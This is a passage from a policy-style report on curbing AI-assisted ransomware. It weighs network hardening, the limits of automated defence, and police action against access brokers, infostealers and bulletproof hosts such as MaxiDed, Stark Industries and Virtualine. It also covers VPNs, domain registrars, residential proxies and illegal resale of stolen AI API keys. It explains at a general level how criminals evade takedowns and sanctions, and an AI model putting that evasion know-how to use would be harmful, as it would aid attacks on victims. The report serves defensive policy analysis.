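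The workload has grown since then. Martin quotes the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, as saying that big technology companies now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update. But volunteers and small teams maintain much of the world's software, and they also have to check every AI-assisted report of a flaw. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, argues that reports are multiplying while the capacity to deal with them is not growing. Because of the backlog, some schemes that paid for reports of flaws have closed, including the one run by the maintainers of cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data.

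### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October, PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, needed emergency fixes for two critical flaws that attackers were already exploiting. The flaws could let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).

PHP's maintainers planned to publish the flaws and the fixes together so that attackers would get no head start, but the flaws leaked a day early, according to *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026). Some attackers may already have known about them, since Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the patches came out. By the time the patches arrived on 21 October, several security companies had seen exploitation attempts and demonstration code was appearing, according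 to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026).

Installing the fix was difficult. InfoQ found operators spending the day trying to work out whether they ran PHP, where to get the corrected version and how to check that it had installed properly. The emergency releases covered versions 8.2 to 8.5, but Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026) reported that the flaws went back to version 5. Anyone still running an old version had to upgrade, find a fix from another source or accept the risk. AI had little to do with these delays; many owners did not know what software was running on their own machines.

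An owner who cannot install a fix at once can still reduce exposure. CISA advises taking the machine offline or protecting it in some other way. Taking a website offline keeps visitors away for a while, but it also blocks attackers, whether or not a patch exists.

CircleID's *PHP Releases Emergency Security Patches as Researchers Report Exploit Attempts* reports that authorities urged immediate updates for internet-facing hosting systems. Few products get that kind of attention. Owners of an obscure accounting package might never hear about an equally serious flaw.

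### Can small organisations keep up?

Critics of hardening say that the advice is sound but most organisations will never follow it. The NCSC has given much the same advice for years, and its *Cyber chief* (2026) acknowledges that "tech on the cheap" has left British organisations exposed. Verizon's patching figures support the critics, and they may overstate how well the typical small business patches, because companies that have someone measuring their unpatched flaws probably manage them better than a dental practice with no IT staff.

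Roth argues that small organisations used to have some protection because skilled human attackers were scarce and concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scanning. AI agents make it practical to study a small firm's custom software, forgotten web addresses and old versions of its website. If Roth is right, small firms now need defences against the kind of targeted attacks that only large ones used to face, but don't have the money to pay for them.

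Supporters of hardening argue that the most useful steps for a small firm involve removing things it doesn't use, which takes less continuous effort than patching. A firm that closes an unused remote login no longer has to monitor it. Supporters also argue that a small firm can hand the work to someone better at it, for example by renting its e-mail and website from a large provider that patches them for every customer at once.

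Relying on suppliers carries its own risk, because they have weaknesses too. Third parties were involved in 48% of the breaches in Verizon's latest data, a share 60% higher than the year before. Only 23% of third-party organisations had fully fixed gaps in multi-factor authentication on their cloud accounts. Moving to a careful provider probably makes a small firm safer, but spreading its data across a dozen careless ones probably doesn't.

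Money and staff do not solve the problem either. *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA has dealt with numerous incidents involving hacking frameworks at federal and state agencies, though CISA would not say how many federal agencies attackers had breached. Large organisations have more security staff, but they also have more machines, more suppliers and more old systems that staff are afraid to switch off.

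### Why defenders cannot automate as freely

AI could in principle help defenders as much as attackers, by patching systems and shutting out intruders at the same speed. The NCSC doubts that this will happen soon. *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026), by Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, starts from a maxim he credits to the security researcher Halvar Flake, that attackers face technical problems while defenders face political ones.

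Chismon, as summarised by Martin, argues that attackers get clearer feedback than defenders. An exploit either works or it does not, and an AI agent can keep trying until it does. Defenders often have no such signal, since a quiet network may be secure or may contain an unnoticed intruder. Defenders also risk more from a mistake. A failed attack usually does the attacker little harm, but a bad patch can cut off every employee who works from home, and a careless firewall rule can stop the company taking orders. Chismon therefore thinks that a person has to weigh each defensive action and be accountable for it.

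The remaining problem for defenders is speed. Zorz notes that an attack can go from the first foothold to data theft in minutes. Roth points out that an alert may arrive within seconds while the decision to take an important system offline still takes an hour. In those cases, it helps little that the frameworks are noisy, because the company knows about the attack but cannot act in time.

CISA advises organisations to name in advance the people who may act during an incident and to give them containment measures that managers have already approved and tested. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) treats the need for speed as the main message of the guidance. The NCSC suggests judging whether a measure is suitable for automation by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one employee's laptop does well on all five,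 since it affects one person and the company can undo it in a minute, while shutting down the system that runs a hospital's operating theatres does badly on most of them.

Some automated defence is already sensible, and the gap between attackers and defenders is probably narrower for simple containment than Chismon's general argument implies. The NCSC is building Cyber Shield, a system that will use AI agents to find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon still advises organisations to keep improving their security in the traditional way, because they cannot yet rely on agentic defence.

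### Does hardening create a chokepoint?

Owners can harden their networks without a court order, help from foreign police or the cooperation of a cryptocurrency exchange, and the protection works against spies and vandals as well as ransomware crews.

Hardening targets does badly on the other criteria. Criminals have to break into some network, but they can replace a well-defended target with a weaker one with almost no effort. Millions of separate owners make the security decisions, so there is also no small group of suppliers to act on. CISA can use binding directives to order federal civilian agencies to patch, but it can only advise most other organisations.

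Hardening may therefore reduce crime much less than it improves each owner's safety. The invented ransomware crew described earlier could negotiate with at most 12 victims a month once AI did its hacking. Suppose its agents try 1,000 networks a month and get into 50. If better security halves their success rate, the crew still gets into 25, about twice as many as it can handle. It completes fewer attacks only if the success rate drops below 1.2%, a cut of more than three quarters, and even then the agents could compensate by trying more networks.

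The crew would still have fewer victims to choose from and might have to attack poorer ones. But a modest, uneven improvement in security mostly changes who gets attacked. Hardening reduces the total number of attacks only if it reaches a very large share of possible victims. That is most feasible where one organisation can secure many systems at once, as a hosting company does when it updates PHP for all its customers.

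## The case for disrupting the sellers of access

Millions of separate owners decide how well their networks are protected, but far fewer criminals supply the stolen access that ransomware crews buy. An operation against one supplier could therefore prevent attacks on many victims. Police have repeatedly acted on this argument since 2024. Several of the services they took down came back within months, and rivals gained customers in the meantime.

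### From an infected computer to a ransomware crew

Much of the access on sale starts with an infostealer or a loader. A loader installs other malware on a computer, which gives criminals a way back in.

Gootloader is a loader that has infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Its operators spread it through fake legal documents on hacked websites (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). They then used the infected computers to infect others and sold access to those machines to ransomware crews, according to the US Justice Department's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026).

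*Tracking What Works* (2026), a study of infostealer campaigns, notes that infostealers also rely mainly on deceiving people. Patching does little to stop a program that the user chose to install, and the criminals who distribute such programs gain little from AI that finds software flaws.

Infostealers collect huge numbers of logins, most of which are of no use to a ransomware crew. The *StealC Historical Bot Infection Special Report* (2026), from Shadowserver, a non-profit that warns the owners of infected machines, covers almost a year of thefts by one infostealer, StealC. StealC took 29.5 million login records from about 385,000 computers, an average of about 77 each. The e-mail addresses in those records came mainly from big public providers, with a few from each of many businesses, schools and government bodies. Initial access brokers make their money by finding the valuable logins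 in this smaller group.

Single logins are cheap. *Malware Finances and Operations* (Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley, 2023) found a median price of $5 on Genesis Market, a criminal shop whose web domains the FBI seized that year, and $7 on its rival Database Market. Access to a company's network costs more, but its price has fallen. Darkweb IQ, a company that monitors criminal markets, put the average at $1,427 in early 2023 and $439 in early 2026, according to *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (2026) by the cryptocurrency-tracing firm Chainalysis. Access that gives control of a whole company network still sells at a premium.

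Darkweb IQ counted about 8,900 private offers of access in 2025, with monthly totals between 460 and 1,127. Seizing a forum or an online shop would not stop sales that brokers arrange privately.

### Why one seller matters to many victims

The trade in access is small compared with the ransomware business it supports. Chainalysis estimates that brokers received at least $14 million in cryptocurrency in 2025, while ransomware crews received about $820 million. In Chainalysis's report, Corsin Camichel, founder of the ransomware-tracking service eCrime.ch, argues that taking down a single ransomware brand no longer affects the others much, and that brokers and shared tools are now better targets.

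The two totals are only loosely comparable because brokers also sell to each other and to criminals who don't use ransomware, and many ransomware attacks involve no broker.

The low price of access also weakens the argument. The hypothetical ransomware crew described earlier took in an average of $40,000 per attack. If police made access ten times as expensive, the crew would pay about $4,400 instead of $439, which would make little difference to it. Operations against sellers therefore have to make access scarce, because raising the price will not deter many crews.

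A second benefit does not depend on scarcity. When police seize an infostealer's servers, they often recover the stolen logins and can warn their owners. If the owners then change their passwords and sign out of every open session, the criminals' copies are useless, even if the seller resumes business a week later.

### Do payments to brokers give a month's warning?

Chainalysis reports that jumps in payments to brokers typically come about 30 days before increases in ransom payments and in victims named on leak sites. The analysis behind that claim shows a pattern too weak for defenders to treat a busy period for brokers as a reliable alarm.

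Chainalysis took the 25% of days in 2025 on which brokers received the most money. For the 30 days after each one, it added up how far ransom payments and leak-site posts about American victims exceeded the year's average. Payments rose above average almost immediately, and leak-site posts did so after a lull of about ten days. The 30 days is the period Chainalysis examined, not a measured delay between buying access and attacking.

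A running total like this keeps climbing as long as payments stay even slightly above average. Ransom payments averaged about $2.25 million a day in 2025. If they ran 10% higher (an invented figure) for 30 days, the excess would reach about $6.7 million, even if nothing unusual happened on the thirtieth day.

The immediate rise also comes too soon for the purchases to have caused it, because a crew that buys access still has to carry out most of the attack. It seems more likely that brokers and crews are busy at the same times, or that crews that have just collected a ransom spend some of it on access for the next attack.

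An alarm based on this pattern would be on most of the time. A quarter of the year is about 91 days. If those days were evenly spread, one would fall every four days, and almost every date would be within 30 days of several of them. If they were bunched together, the alarm would mark a few busy seasons, which may have had some other cause.

Analysts working in real time would also have less data, because linking cryptocurrency addresses to criminals takes months. Chainalysis, for example, raised its estimate of 2024 ransom payments from $813 million to $892 million over the following year. Even a good version of the signal would show only that attacks were likely somewhere. Recovered logins are a more useful warning because they identify particular victims.

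### How quickly the sellers came back

In May 2025 the authorities seized more than 2,300 domains from Lumma, then a leading infostealer. The operators said that police had remotely wiped their central server but had not seized it, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Lumma infostealer returns after May police crackdown*. SecurityWeek reported that the developer said this was because the server was in a country where the police had no access.

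The security firm Trend Micro saw only a slight dip that month in the number of its customers' accounts that Lumma targeted. Lumma began rebuilding within weeks and was close to its old level by July.

An anonymous leak seems to have hurt Lumma more. After someone exposed its alleged core members, Trend Micro recorded a marked decline in its activity, and many customers moved to two rival infostealers, Vidar and StealC. Lumma later recovered from the leak too.

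Most other large actions against access suppliers are part of Operation Endgame, a Europol-coordinated police campaign against the malware that ransomware crews depend on.

| Date | Services targeted | What the authorities took | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Lumma | More than 2,300 domains | Near its old level by July |
| November 2025 (Endgame) | Rhadamanthys, VenomRAT, Elysium | More than 1,025 servers, 20 domains, one arrest | StealC and another malware service, Amadey, infected over 140,000 computers in two weeks of May 2026 |
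| June 2026 (Endgame) | SocGholish, Amadey, StealC | 326 servers, 142 domains, €41 million in cryptocurrency blocked | StealC was running on more than 100 servers by November |
| November 2026 (Endgame) | Gootloader, StealC, CastleRAT | 235 servers, 257 domains, no arrests | Too recent to measure |

The figures for November 2025 come from National Technology News' *Europol leads global strike on cybercrime networks*, and those for infections in May 2026 from Piracy Monitor's *Europol coordinates law enforcement action, downing three malware botnets*. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Operation Endgame 3.0 Dismantles Three Major Malware Networks*, Rhadamanthys had become a leading infostealer only after an earlier round of Endgame disrupted its competitors, so the police were targeting a service that their previous success had helped.

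The market for access to companies did not clearly shrink either. Darkweb IQ counted 725 private offers in May 2025, when the authorities hit Lumma and several loaders, and 1,127 in June, the year's highest. The June rise may have come from brokers selling access they already held. Offers fell to 460 in November but recovered to 675 by January 2026, slightly more than in January 2025. Chainalysis accepts that the disruptions of 2025 did not sharply reduce the volume of attacks, and the number of victims groups claimed on their leak sites rose by 50%. It might have risen further without the takedowns.

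Police who favour these operations respond that they should carry them out more often. German investigators traced StealC's new servers to a hosting company that the FBI had seized in October, according to *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year* (Martin, 2026). Carsten Meywirth, head of cybercrime at Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office, said that anyone who rebuilds after a police action "leaves new leads that we will pursue."

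The two strikes on StealC were about five months apart. If it recovers in two months, as Lumma did, police striking at that pace can keep it impaired for at most two months in every five, and its customers can switch to a competitor in the meantime. Repeated strikes would work better if they hit all the leading infostealers at once.

### Gootloader and the cleaning of other people's machines

In the Gootloader operation, the authorities seized 14 servers and 218 domains. They also removed malware from 681 hacked websites, so the operators lost the pages that infected visitors. The Justice Department linked Gootloader to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, with losses of about $28.8 million.

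That is roughly $650,000 per victim, but there have been only five or six known victims a year since 2018. Investigators have probably missed some, but removing Gootloader completely would still have a small effect on a crime that claims thousands of victims a year.

The method raises a legal question because the owners of the hacked websites were victims, not suspects. Police who remove malware from a server change files on someone else's machine, often before the owner knows it is infected. The owner may reasonably ask who pays if the clean-up breaks the website, and what else the police could see on the server. In the United States, the Justice Department acted under warrants, so a judge approved the intrusion beforehand. An American warrant does not settle whether the FBI may do the same to a server in another country, which is one reason to work with local police.

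The alternative is to notify owners and let them remove the malware themselves. Shadowserver helped to notify Gootloader's victims through internet providers and national response teams. This approach is less intrusive and reaches many more machines. In June 2026 Shadowserver shared data on about 1.4 million websites that the loader SocGholish had compromised, while the accompanying police operation cleaned 14,971. But a notice achieves nothing if the owner ignores it, and a criminal who still has a site's password can infect it again after police clean it. The authorities therefore also told website owners to change their passwords, turn on a second login check and install patches.

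Martin reports that the same round recovered about 6.4 million stolen logins from more than 40,000 victims. Otto gives 6.4 million as the number of victims, but that would mean barely one login each, which is unlikely for an infostealer. Victims can check for their details on public services such as Have I Been Pwned. Some will check too late, because seizing a server does not remove the copies that buyers already have. *Tracking What Works* describes stolen records circulating by the million on criminal platforms.

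### FortiBleed and the crews that find their own access

All of these operations depend on ransomware crews continuing to buy access. A crew that can break in without help needs a broker less, and a campaign called FortiBleed is an example.

The FortiBleed campaign targets FortiGate devices, which companies use as firewalls and as gateways for staff who log in remotely. The attackers try reused or leaked passwords, then collect more logins from the devices they get into. Greig (2026) reports in *FBI, Secret Service add to warnings of FortiBleed credential stealing campaign* that the attackers had compromised more than 86,000 devices by October 2026.

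The security firm SOCRadar first judged the operators to be brokers, but changed its view after the group left some of its own servers exposed. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026) describes a team of more than 20 people with separate roles, who tracked their targets in a shared spreadsheet and ranked them by revenue. One member, known as Toxman, was logged in to the negotiation panels of two ransomware-as-a-service groups, INC and Lynx. The same team was therefore both stealing access and demanding ransoms.

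But it did not abandon the market. The FBI and the Secret Service say the hackers either used their access or sold it, and that brokers offered FortiBleed access to affiliates linked to INC and Lynx and to another ransomware operation, Payload. The security firm Arctic Wolf thinks the campaign either sells access or both sells and uses it.

AI helped the team, but the campaign would probably have been possible without it. Toxman used AI models to write tools, plan attacks on FortiGate devices and search other software for unknown flaws. SOCRadar considers it highly likely that this search produced a working attack on Nextcloud, a file-sharing program, though it had not confirmed this in July. But access to the FortiGate devices came largely from passwords, and Arctic Wolf did not confirm that an exploited flaw was the main way in. Toxman also still visited a criminal forum for tools and AI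 accounts.

The campaign's most important lesson for operations against sellers is that the team used little of its access. SOCRadar (2026) found that the attackers had gained administrator-level access to 409 targets and full control of the company network behind 354 of them. It confirmed at least 12 ransomware deployments, about one for every 30 networks under full control. Some of the other intrusions may have been unfinished or ended in data theft alone. If this ratio is even roughly typical, police could remove half of a crew's access and the crew would still have far more than it could use.

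### Which sellers would be hard to replace?

Easier hacking could shrink the brokers' market, because capable crews would no longer need them, or it could increase the supply of access for sale. So far there is more evidence of increased supply. Darkweb IQ attributes the fall in prices to automation, AI-assisted tools and the growing number of infostealer logs, which have produced a glut of access that is cheap but hard to use. Its figures end in early 2026, before Artex and similar frameworks spread. In the same period, software flaws did not displace other ways into ransomware victims. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations hit by ransomware, found that exploited flaws were no longer the most common cause of attacks, as they had been for the previous three years.

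Raw logins and ordinary footholds are therefore a poor chokepoint. Crews can find their own, and infostealer customers can switch to another brand. Police can reach domains and rented servers in cooperating countries, but the people who run the services often live elsewhere. None of the actions in November 2026 led to an arrest.

Access that a broker has already checked and that gives control of a whole network is a better target for disruption. Its price is still high, which suggests that it is scarce, and presumably fewer sellers can supply it. Weaker crews, which Singh expects to stay dependent on the market, would have the most trouble replacing it. But software is good at checking and sorting logins, and Toxman appears to have used an AI agent to build programs that test stolen logins in bulk, so the premium for checked access may not last.

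## The case for cutting off hosting and other rented infrastructure

A ransomware crew that finds its own way into networks, as the FortiBleed team did, still has to rent infrastructure. It needs servers to control the intrusion and store the stolen files, and usually domain names. It also uses proxies or virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide where its traffic comes from. Many attackers now also pay for access to an AI model.

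AI can write malware, but it cannot create the infrastructure that attackers rent. An internet address works only if other networks agree to carry traffic to it, and a domain works only once a registry has recorded it. A closed AI model runs only on machines that its developer controls or approves. AI can do the clerical work of renting, though. In *Online Scams, Crypto Fraud, and Digital Extortion*, testimony to the US Congress for the Institute for Security and Technology, Stifel (2026) expects AI agents to speed up the registration of malicious domains.

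### How a bulletproof host survives

The first bulletproof hosts ran their own networks. These were full of criminal sites and easy to spot, so defenders blocked them or pressed their suppliers to disconnect them. Later hosts rented servers from ordinary hosting companies and resold them to criminals, which mixed the abuse with legitimate traffic. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) describes this history and a third type, the marketplace, which lets independent resellers offer servers to criminals under a single brand.

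Shell companies protect hosts from legal pressure. Virtualine, a Russian-speaking host, advertised an "additional protection plan" for customers who were the subject of an official police request. Virtualine would move the customer's server to a shell company with no visible connection to itself and switch the server back on, according to the US Department of Justice's *"Bulletproof" website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026).

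Some hosts are hard to block because they keep changing machines. The host yalishanda used a technique called fast flux, in which visitors reach a criminal site through a changing set of front machines that hide the real server. If a defender blocks one, another replaces it. Intel 471's *A New Era of Bulletproof Hosting Providers Emerge* (2026) found yalishanda's front machines at 19 hosting companies.

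All of these hosts depend on upstream providers, the larger companies that connect them to the rest of the internet. The security firm TrendAI notes that an upstream provider can reassign a block of addresses to a host's new company. Other upstream providers may not know whom they are serving, or may not check carefully. Blocking an upstream provider's whole network would also cut off its honest customers. Official guidance from the United States and its partners warns of this risk, according to Security Boulevard's *U.S., International Partners Target Bulletproof Hosting Services* (2025).

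### Many criminals, few suppliers

Supporters of acting against infrastructure point out that many criminal groups use the same services. Five ransomware groups, including Qilin, INC and DragonForce, paid the bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine, as did the operators of StealC, an infostealer that police acted against twice in 2026. *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine* (Kapko, 2026) cites an estimate by TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, that Virtualine took almost a fifth of the criminal money reaching the dozens of bulletproof hosts TRM tracked in 2026. The estimate covers only payments that TRM could identify.

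A criminal VPN called First VPN served at least 25 ransomware groups, according to the FBI. Stifel told Congress that Google saw 550 threat actors using the proxy network IPIDEA in the week before a January 2026 takedown of the network.

Other evidence that groups share hosts is weaker. TechRadar's *Bulletproof hosting providers renting cheap infrastructure to supply virtual machines* reports that Sophos found thousands of servers with identical Windows set-ups, some linked to LockBit, Conti, BlackCat and Qilin. The servers ran on the same management software, VMmanager, so the groups may have had different hosts that used it.

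Running infrastructure also takes constant, dull work. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, drew on a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels. They identify the "boring" logistical work of administration, customer management and cashing out as a key barrier to expanding many criminal businesses, especially when police and infrastructure companies make it harder. Every forced move adds to this work, and some of the people doing it may tire of it and quit. But Hughes and colleagues also found that criminals had adopted AI most usefully in logistics and automation, such as running fake accounts and writing approach e-mails. If AI agents learn to move servers and restore websites reliably, wearing people out will become less effective.

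### What MaxiDed's records showed

The best evidence on the economics of bulletproof hosting comes from MaxiDed, a provider that Dutch and Thai police shut down in May 2018. Police arrested two men, allegedly its owner and administrator, and gave Noroozian and colleagues access to a database covering more than seven years.

MaxiDed was a marketplace where merchants listed servers from ordinary hosting companies and stated which kinds of abuse they would tolerate. When a customer paid in advance, the merchant bought the server and MaxiDed kept a 20% fee. Customers never learned that the merchants existed. If the hosting company discovered the abuse and shut the server down, the customer lost the rest of the prepaid rent, so most customers rented for short periods and treated servers as disposable.

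MaxiDed's merchants drew on 394 hosting companies. Just 15 of those supplied more than half of the servers sold, but if they had been cut off, the merchants could have turned to the other 379. The merchants had already listed over 50,000 server packages, far more than customers wanted. The merchants were harder to replace, since two of the 14 made 94% of the sales of servers for abuse. But investigators could probably have identified those two only from MaxiDed's internal records.

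Noroozian and colleagues saw more promise in targeting the thin profits of MaxiDed, a company that rented out servers for abuse. These servers cost only 40% to 54% more than similar ordinary ones. Over seven years, MaxiDed took in about $3.4 million and kept about $280,000 before paying for staff, offices and equipment. A 9% rise in its costs would have wiped out that profit.

That calculation makes MaxiDed look more fragile than it was. About $400,000 of its losses came from bills left unpaid by DepFile, its owners' file-sharing business and a major hub for child sexual abuse material. Without that debt, costs would have had to rise by 25%. DepFile earned about $4.4 million in the same period, so the owners had a reason to keep the host running even at a loss.

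Hosting companies can also raise costs for abusive customers by shutting down their servers sooner. If they did so after ten days instead of 30, a customer who needs a server for a month would have to rent three, tripling the cost. For the invented ransomware crew described earlier, which spends $2,000 on servers for each of its 12 monthly attacks, that would add $48,000 a month and reduce its profit from $384,000 to $336,000. The crew would carry on, but a spammer who makes a few dollars per thousand messages might have to give up.

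### Sanctions and the hosts that came back

Since 2025, governments have tried to raise the cost of hosting through sanctions, which freeze a company's assets and forbid people in the sanctioning country to do business with it. Several sanctioned hosts kept operating under other names.

| Provider | Action | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Zservers | US, British and Australian sanctions, February 2025; Dutch police seized 127 servers | Stopped taking new orders but kept serving existing customers |
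| Stark Industries | EU sanctions, May 2025 | New brand after nine days |
| Aeza | US sanctions, July 2025 | Linked company founded two days later |
| Media Land (yalishanda) | US, British and Australian sanctions, November 2025 | Still fully operational in April 2026 |

*FBI seizes 'bulletproof' hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering* (Martin, 2026) describes most of these actions. The account of Zservers comes from Intel 471, which saw a message from the Zservers seller on a criminal forum.

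Stark Industries, a British-registered host that the EU accused of enabling Russian cyber operations, began moving its infrastructure before the EU sanctioned it. Recorded Future's *One Step Ahead* reconstructs this from the records of RIPE NCC, the organisation that allocates internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East. In April 2025 Stark transferred blocks of Russian addresses to a recently founded company called UFO Hosting. On 8 May reporters published a leaked list of planned sanctions, and five days later Stark's parent company registered a new entity with RIPE. The EU imposed the sanctions on 20 May but did not include the parent company. On 29 May the parent announced that it had transferred everything to a new brand, THE.Hosting, whose legal owner was a Dutch company that presented itself as a recruitment firm.

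The customers' business continued. Krebs on Security (2025) found in September that the sanctions had done little to stop Stark from rebranding. GreyNoise, which monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, saw the malicious traffic shift from the old network to the Dutch company's network between August and November 2025. But the new arrangement left servers within reach of Dutch police, who in May 2026 seized 800 of them and arrested two men in an investigation into Stark's infrastructure.

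Aeza moved just as quickly. *HYPERCORE LTD*, a London company that the United States later linked to Aeza, was founded on 3 July 2025, two days after the Aeza sanctions, according to its US sanctions-list entry. US sanctions also did not bind Aeza's European suppliers as EU sanctions would have. VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, reported that the EU had not sanctioned Aeza, and quoted the Swedish non-profit Qurium accusing the German network Aurologic of providing the connectivity that kept Aeza online.

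A Russian court disrupted the bulletproof hosting company Media Land more than the sanctions did. Krebs on Security's *Meet the World's Biggest 'Bulletproof' Hoster* (2019) reported that its operator, Alexander Volosovik, known online as yalishanda, had been in the business for at least a decade. In April 2026 a customer complained that the service had been down for days, and Intel 471 then found a court record showing Volosovik was under house arrest in a payment fraud case. A leading criminal forum also banned him.

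His hosting only partly collapsed. Intel 471 tracked 2,240 customer domains in April and found 1,439 still active in June, of which 1,156 were still on infrastructure it associated with yalishanda. Those 1,156 are about 80% of the domains still active, the figure Intel 471 gives, but only 52% of the original 2,240. The arrest may not explain all of the roughly 800 domains that became inactive, because criminals often abandon domains.

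Intel 471 concludes that the pressure has fragmented the market, and that former resellers and new brands have taken over displaced customers. Newcomers may be careless about security at first, which makes them easier to investigate. An experienced host called ccweb, however, seems to have taken its business private. If hosts accept customers only by referral, police will find it harder to observe them, but beginners will also find it harder to rent a server.

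### Seizing the service itself

In May 2026 police dismantled 33 servers belonging to First VPN, and Ukrainian authorities questioned its administrator at the request of French investigators. Europol said the service had appeared in "almost every major cybercrime investigation" it had supported in recent years, the news site The Record reported.

First VPN had promised customers that it stored no user data, according to heise online's *Europol takes down VPN service*. Investigators still identified 506 of its users, out of up to 5,000 by French police's estimate. The operation produced 83 intelligence packages and helped 21 investigations that Europol was supporting, according to Digital Watch's *Europol dismantles cybercriminal VPN linked to ransomware investigations*. Dutch police messaged every user to say that police had identified them. Police may have had only an account name for most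 users, but the message still gives customers a reason to distrust the next VPN that promises to keep no records.

Other services like First VPN will appear. Eurojust's *Coordinated action cuts off access to VPN service used by ransomware groups* (2021) announced the seizure of DoubleVPN, a similar service, five years before police took down First VPN. SC Media's *U.S. sanctions VPN provider and cryptor seller for aiding ransomware gangs* (2026) reports that the US Treasury followed the First VPN takedown in July 2026 with sanctions on the service, its administrator and a seller of tools that disguise malware. The Treasury had never sanctioned a VPN provider before, according to TechSpot's *US Treasury sanctions a VPN provider and its administrator* (2026). Because the servers were already gone, the sanctions mainly make it harder for the administrator to start again.

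In October 2026, the FBI seized the domain of the main website of Virtualine, a hosting provider. The Justice Department did not name Virtualine's operators or announce any charges. In Russia, CNews' *Выведен из строя знаменитый «пуленепробиваемый» хостинг. Домен изъят ФБР* (2026) reported that Virtualine had also lost most of its servers, but the Justice Department claimed only the domain. The department also acknowledged that Virtualine was still hosting a site that had drawn a complaint about child abuse images. TRM warned that seizing a domain disrupts how customers find a service, but does not prove that those customers have lost their servers.

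Only about 5% of the direct payments that TRM traced to Virtualine in 2026 came from ransomware. A Russian drug marketplace accounted for nearly 44% and a sextortion scheme for almost 17%. Closing such a host completely would affect many kinds of crime at once, but finding a new host is a small expense for ransomware crews.

### Domains and other people's home connections

Domain names look like a more promising place to intervene because a few registrars, the companies that sell domains, sell most of the malicious ones. Stifel cites a study for ICANN, the body that oversees the domain system, which found that 20 of the roughly 3,000 accredited registrars had registered 84% of the malicious domains in its sample. She proposes letting only customers with an established reputation register domains in bulk, and checking whether an applicant for a name resembling a well-known brand is a real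 business.

Stifel does not compare the 84% figure with the 20 registrars' share of all domain registrations. Large registrars sell more domains of every kind, so the 20 could include big companies with ordinary rates of abuse as well as small ones that criminals favour. Her proposed rules would make sense either way, since changing the practice of 20 companies would cover most malicious registrations. The rules would probably work best against phishing, which needs large numbers of convincing names. They would do less against ransomware, because criminals can use hacked websites, as Gootloader did, and ransomware groups often put their leak sites on Tor, an anonymity network whose addresses do not come from registrars.

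Residential proxies raise a different legal problem. They route an attacker's traffic through people's homes, so a login attempt from abroad can appear to come from a house near the victim's office. The software that turns a device into a proxy often comes bundled with an app, a browser extension or a cheap streaming box, and the owner may have agreed to it by accepting licence terms without reading them. Stifel explains that this agreement leaves police and service providers few ways to disrupt the networks. The supply also grows quickly. The operators of a botnet (a network of infected devices) called Kimwolf used residential proxies to reach vulnerable devices inside home networks and took over more than two million within weeks.

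### Resold access to AI models

Most recently, attackers have begun renting AI models, sometimes from the illegal resellers that the NCSC partly blames for the low cost of the autumn's attacks. AI companies sell access through an interface called an API, where a secret key identifies each customer. Illegal resellers steal keys or get them by opening accounts under false names, then use them to pass on their own customers' requests.

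The arrangement resembles MaxiDed because the AI company deals with the reseller's account, not with the person who typed the request. Reviewing an account's requests together therefore reveals less, since a reseller's account may carry requests from many unrelated people. When the company bans the account, the reseller can switch to another. Stealing access may also get easier, since Martin reports an NCSC warning that AI can now find a forgotten key in minutes. If that key opens a company's AI account, the intruder can sell access to it.

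AI companies can act against resellers by canceling stolen keys and looking for accounts whose requests seem to come from many unrelated people. Cloud providers can do the same for the models they sell, and can shut down the servers that relay the requests. Payment firms can refuse to handle the resellers' sales, though MaxiDed's customers moved to cryptocurrency when services such as PayPal became harder to use. There is still little public evidence on how quickly AI resellers recover.

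Open-weight models limit how much any of this can achieve. An attacker who downloads one needs no API key, only suitable chips, which many companies rent out. A cloud provider has little reason to notice a purchase as small as the $50 of computing used in AISI's fastest Zero Energy run. Cutting off resellers would push attackers onto models a few months behind the best closed ones, which would have made little difference to most of the autumn's attackers.

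### Checking who is renting

Cloud companies could check customers' identities before renting them servers or chips, as banks do when they open an account. MaxiDed's records suggest how this might help. Outsiders could not see the two merchants who made most of its sales, but the hosting companies that supplied them had their account and payment details. An identity check by those companies might have exposed a bulk buyer using false papers, and would have added costs to a business with little profit to absorb them.

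But the check identifies only the person who signs up. A reseller with a respectable front company can pass it and then rent to anyone. The Dutch recruitment firm behind THE.Hosting shows how easily a host can find such a front. Some of the business would also move to countries without such a rule, and honest customers elsewhere would have to hand over their documents.

Even so, pushing criminals towards mainstream providers helps, because the authorities can reach those companies. In June 2026 the US authorities seized a cloud account that held the back-end systems of several subsidiaries of the Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that prosecutors accuse of laundering money from scams (IRS, *Justice Department seizes backend infrastructure used by the Huione group*, 2026). When yalishanda's customers moved, their most common destination was Cloudflare, a large American company, which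 took 84 of the domains. Intel 471 stresses that this is not evidence that Cloudflare knowingly supports them. The police can now use a court order or a well-documented complaint to reach sites that the old host would have protected.

### Which rented service comes closest to a chokepoint?

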